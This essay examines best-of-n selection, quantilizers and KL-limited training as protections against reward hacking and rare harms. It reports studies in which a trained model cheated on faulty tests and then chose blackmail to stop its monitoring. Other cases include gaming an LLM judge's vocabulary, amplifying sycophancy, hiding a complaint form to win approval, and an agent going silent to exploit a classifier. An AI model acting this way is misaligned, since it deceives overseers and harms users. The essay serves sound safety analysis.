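Changing a model's weights can affect its behavior outside the training task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems. The tests contained deliberate errors, so a program could pass only by cheating, for example by exiting before the tests ran. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a company from monitoring it. Models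 that were trained but did not learn to cheat did not behave worse in these scenarios, so the cheating seems to be responsible.

A prompt that described the cheating as acceptable during training prevented most of this side effect. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents with a similar message did not prevent it. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about a behaviour are evidently a poor guide to how later training will change the model.

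Selection avoids this side effect, but it can still return programs that cheat. If 1% of the reference model's programs cheated, best-of-16 with the same faulty tests would return a cheating program about 15% of the time. With selection, though, repairing the tests would solve the problem at once.

The advantage shrinks if the system saves its winning answers and uses them as examples in later prompts. Wahi describes an automatic prompt revision that raised a system's pass rate with a language model judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve. No weights changed, but the revised prompt would have affected every later answer.

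### A ceiling on rare harms

The number of candidates limits how much damage a bad reward model can do. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$. Best-of-n can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the $n$ candidates is harmful, so

$$P(\text{harm})\leq 1-(1-p)^n\leq np.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $n=1{,}000$, the probability of selecting a harmful answer stays just below one in a thousand. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which answers are harmful, and it holds for every reward model, including one that an attacker designed to pick the most harmful answer.

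A limit on KL divergence protects much less well against rare harms. Best-of-1,000 is at most 5.91 nats from the reference model. A trained model could be equally close and give the harmful answers 48% of the time, because

$$0.478\ln\frac{0.478}{10^{-6}}+0.522\ln\frac{0.522}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 5.91.$$

Training may never find such a model, but the KL limit doesn't rule it out.

The ceiling applies to each answer separately. If a service gives a million answers a day and its reference model would produce one harmful answer among them, best-of-1,000 could produce almost 1,000 harmful answers a day. That rate may be tolerable for rude replies but not for instructions that get someone killed.

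### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) studies this kind of guarantee. A $q$-quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ as ranked by expected utility. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of sampling from the trusted distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

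Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer can each make an output at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Taylor showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that respect such a limit. Sriraman and Block suggest choosing at random from the top $1/M$ of a large sample, which is approximately a quantilizer with $q=1/M$.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, expresses the guarantee in terms of reward. Assume that the proxy reward never underrates an action, and let $k$ be the average amount by which it overrates actions from the trusted distribution. The average true reward is then at least the average proxy reward in the top fraction minus $k/q$. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this lower bound is

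$$1-\frac q2-\frac kq.$$

With $k=0.01$, the bound is 0.49 for $q=1$, rises to 0.86 for $q=\sqrt{2k}\approx 0.14$, and falls to just below zero for $q=0.01$. Over the same range, the average proxy reward keeps rising, from 0.5 to 0.995. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance until there is a failure, possibly a sudden one. The essay also raises the question of how to estimate the expected error, which is needed to choose a safe value.

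The guarantee fails if the proxy can score actions far below their true value. Some ordinary actions may have large hidden benefits that offset the hidden harms of others, so the trusted distribution looks harmless on average. A quantilizer could discard the actions with hidden benefits and keep the harmful ones. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, the only way to keep a guarantee is to imitate the trusted distribution.

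Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. Reinforcement learning achieved a high proxy reward but a low true reward on all three tasks. The quantilizers, which were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, earned more true reward than reinforcement learning on every task. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task with $q=0.01$, and they did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Most of their advantage over reinforcement learning therefore came from staying close to human behaviour.

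### Selection at every step

The ceiling rises quickly when a planner selects at every step. If it chooses among $n$ options at each of $T$ steps, each choice can multiply the probability of a continuation by up to $n$, so

$$p_{\text{selected}}(y_1,\dots,y_T)\leq n^T\,p_{\text{ref}}(y_1,\dots,y_T).$$

Selecting from 16 options at each of 10 steps can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $16^{10}$, or about $10^{12}$. This limit would still allow a harm with a probability of one in a million to become certain.

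This can happen in practice, not just in the worst case the formula allows. Suppose a sales agent sends ten messages, and a quarter of the messages its reference model writes contain an exaggeration. One exaggeration does little damage, but ten in a row persuade the customer to buy something they can't afford. The reference model would produce ten in a row about once in a million conversations. If the reward model prefers exaggerations, best-of-16 selection picks one for 99% of messages, so all ten contain one in 90% of conversations.

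Selecting among 16 complete conversations would keep the probability of this harm below 16 in a million, but the agent can't hold 16 conversations with the same customer and keep the best. It could instead choose among fewer candidates for each message. With two candidates per message, selection over ten messages could multiply the probability of harm by at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$, about the same limit as best-of-1,000 for a single answer.

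According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to many-step decision problems and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that harms arise independently. That assumption fails for the sales agent, because the harm comes from the combination of messages.

### The reference model's own behaviour

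Best-of-$n$ selection makes a harmful answer at most $n$ times as likely, but this is reassuring only if the reference model rarely gives one. If 1% of its answers are harmful, best-of-100 can return a harmful one 63% of the time. Developers also often apply selection to models they have already trained on a reward, so the reference model already has any bad behavior that training produced.

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building a quantilizer by prompting a language model to write as a good person with a particular task, sampling many times and keeping the best result. The model might write as someone who only believes they are good or, with enough samples, as a deceptive AI pretending to be a human expert. The post concludes that the method becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable than the reference model. One reply argues that quantilizers are meant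 to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off.

Even a model trained only on the writing of trustworthy people may be less safe than those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a careful imitator must give some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, because it can't rule them out from limited data. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 attempts. The KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the imitator's is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is almost perfect by the measure used in training, although the divergence in the other direction is infinite. Yet best-of-1,000 selection could return that action 63% of the time if the reward model scores it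 highest.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It considers several models that are still plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never proposes it, so selection cannot choose it. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good version of this imitator for a large language model.

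### Planning for predicted approval

A planner can also use a language model to predict how people will react to the results of its actions, and then choose the action with the highest predicted approval. Christiano and colleagues described the main objection to this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, a system protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted view is the same as if the diamond were safe, so a planner that judges plans by that view can't tell the two outcomes apart.

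Suppose a company asks a planner to reduce customer complaints. One plan in 1,000 hides the complaint form, and the model correctly predicts that complaints will almost disappear and the manager will be delighted. Best-of-10 will rarely select such a plan, but best-of-1,000 usually will. Every prediction is correct, so this isn't model exploitation. A more accurate dynamics model wouldn't help unless the planner could also find out what the model predicts about the customers themselves. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for ways to extract a predictor's internal knowledge of the actual situation.

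Training on human approval can reward the same plan, so the objection applies to any method that optimises for the manager's reaction. Selection at least limits how often the plan appears. Judging only an answer's text, rather than its predicted consequences, also gives a system less incentive to manipulate later evidence.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) accepts the objection to direct planning but argues that a predictor has other uses. A user could instead give it an observation, such as a researcher starting a project, and ask what the researcher's report will contain a year later. The predictor would then describe a likely result of human work rather than search for the result people would like best.

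One problem with using a predictor this way is that the user can specify only what an observer would see, not what is true. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that the model might predict text written by a dangerous AI, perhaps without the user realising it.

The distinction also depends on what the user asks for. Sampling predicted futures and keeping those in which the manager approves has the same effect as conditioning on approval, so a prompt that specifies the manager's approval can favour the hidden complaint form just as best-of-n does. Asking for the work of a person the user trusts avoids some of this pressure, but an extremely demanding request could still make an unlikely and unsafe author the best explanation for the text.

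### Tree search instead of reinforcement learning

A forum post, *Proposal*, suggests replacing reinforcement learning from human feedback with Monte Carlo tree search. The system would converse with a person, who scores it at the end, and would plan its messages to maximise that score. The language model would predict both the person's replies and the score. The main aim is to create an agent whose goal is simple to state, so that its safety is easier to study.

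The search converts messages into a compressed code based on the language model's probabilities. A message with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10 bits, and random bits decode into ordinary samples from the model. The search chooses the bits of its own messages but treats the person's bits as random, so it averages over possible replies and avoids optimism bias. It finds sensible messages quickly because they have short codes.

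The goal is predicted approval, which has all the problems described above, even if it may be easy to state. The post notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually optimizes only a model's next message, whereas this agent plans for the whole conversation. It suggests that having the person score every message could remove this difference. The ceiling is also weak, because choosing 40 bits of the code freely can make a conversation $2^{40}$ times more likely, the same factor as choosing among 16 options ten times.

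One reply said that a successful system of this kind would be very dangerous, since current systems are fortunately poor agents. Another thought this unlikely because the search operates only on text. A third answered that text had been enough to produce GPT-3 and that the insights might transfer to systems that act in the world. A fourth argued that any approach to building friendly AI carries risks and that this one would work best with small models because it needs so many samples.

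The most useful reply said that the proposal was very close to what reinforcement learning from human feedback already does. On this view, training steers the model's text towards higher reward while limiting how improbable that text can be under the original model.

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how much an agent's behavior can change within such a limit. They used the Mixtral language model to simulate a student and trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and it could diverge from Mixtral by at most 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then usually said nothing either. The classifier rated this silence as neutral, and the short turns left room for more rewards. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had fallen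 silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence, and continuing added almost no divergence.

GPT-3.5 preferred conversations with the original model 89% of the time, and 85% of the time when the budget was 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token. The same advice applies to selection, because best-of-16 adds at most 1.84 nats of divergence when applied to whole conversations but can add 18.4 when applied to each of ten messages, almost as much as the larger budget in the experiment.

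### How alike selected and trained models are

Selection and training can amplify the same bad habits. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Let $a(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q(y)$ be its reward quantile. They prove that best-of-n changes the probability of agreement by

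$$n\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(a(y),\,q(y)^{n-1}\big),$$

where the covariance is over the reference model's responses. The result for KL-regularised training has the same form, with an exponential function of the reward in place of the power of the quantile. Either method increases agreement when agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high rewards.

Suppose 10% of the lowest-scoring responses agree with the user's mistake, and the share rises steadily to 50% among the highest-scoring. The reference model then agrees 30% of the time. Best-of-16 has an average quantile of 0.94, so it agrees 48% of the time, as does a trained model that reaches the same average quantile by the KL-regularised formula. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose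 subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward during training, and a developer could subtract a similar penalty from the scores in best-of-n.

Selection causes a similar problem in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, with a verifier choosing among the proposed actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Soft best-of-n with 75 candidates helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every type of verifier error.

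*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can be worse than a less accurate one for reinforcement learning. Training depends on the size of the differences in reward, so if the ranking is correct but the differences are tiny, the language model may learn very slowly.

These comparisons support a limited advantage for selection. It can return the same kinds of bad answer as training, and the $n$-fold ceiling offers no real protection against a common fault such as sycophancy. But selection avoids the effect Jose and Stastny measured, in which a learned fault spreads into unrelated behaviour. Their experiments compared training methods, though, and did not include selection with the same faulty tests.

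### Pressure to train

The safety advantages of selection must also be weighed against the cost of generating $n$ candidates for every answer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this cost probably makes the method uncompetitive, since a thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection, and spending the same money on training larger models for longer may bring more improvement. One reply suggested training a second model on the selected answers, if the safety problem had already been solved.

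Repeating that step removes the practical limit on $n$. Suppose a developer trains a model to match best-of-16 exactly, then draws 16 samples from the new model, selects the best and trains again. The second model's answers are the best of 16 groups of 16, which is the same as best-of-256. After ten rounds, the result matches best-of-$16^{10}$, although the developer has drawn only 160 samples for each prompt. Real training would not match these distributions exactly, so even best-of-$16^{10}$ might not be an upper limit.

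Tree search also makes it tempting to train the model on the search results. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can guide large language model decoding and training* (2023) uses search guided by a learned value function both to produce answers and to train the model. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (2024) combines tree search and language models in a loop meant to improve the model without additional human annotations. A developer who adopts such a loop can still record every candidate and score, but the record no longer shows which alternatives the trained model might have given, and replacing the reward model no longer undoes its effect on the trained model.
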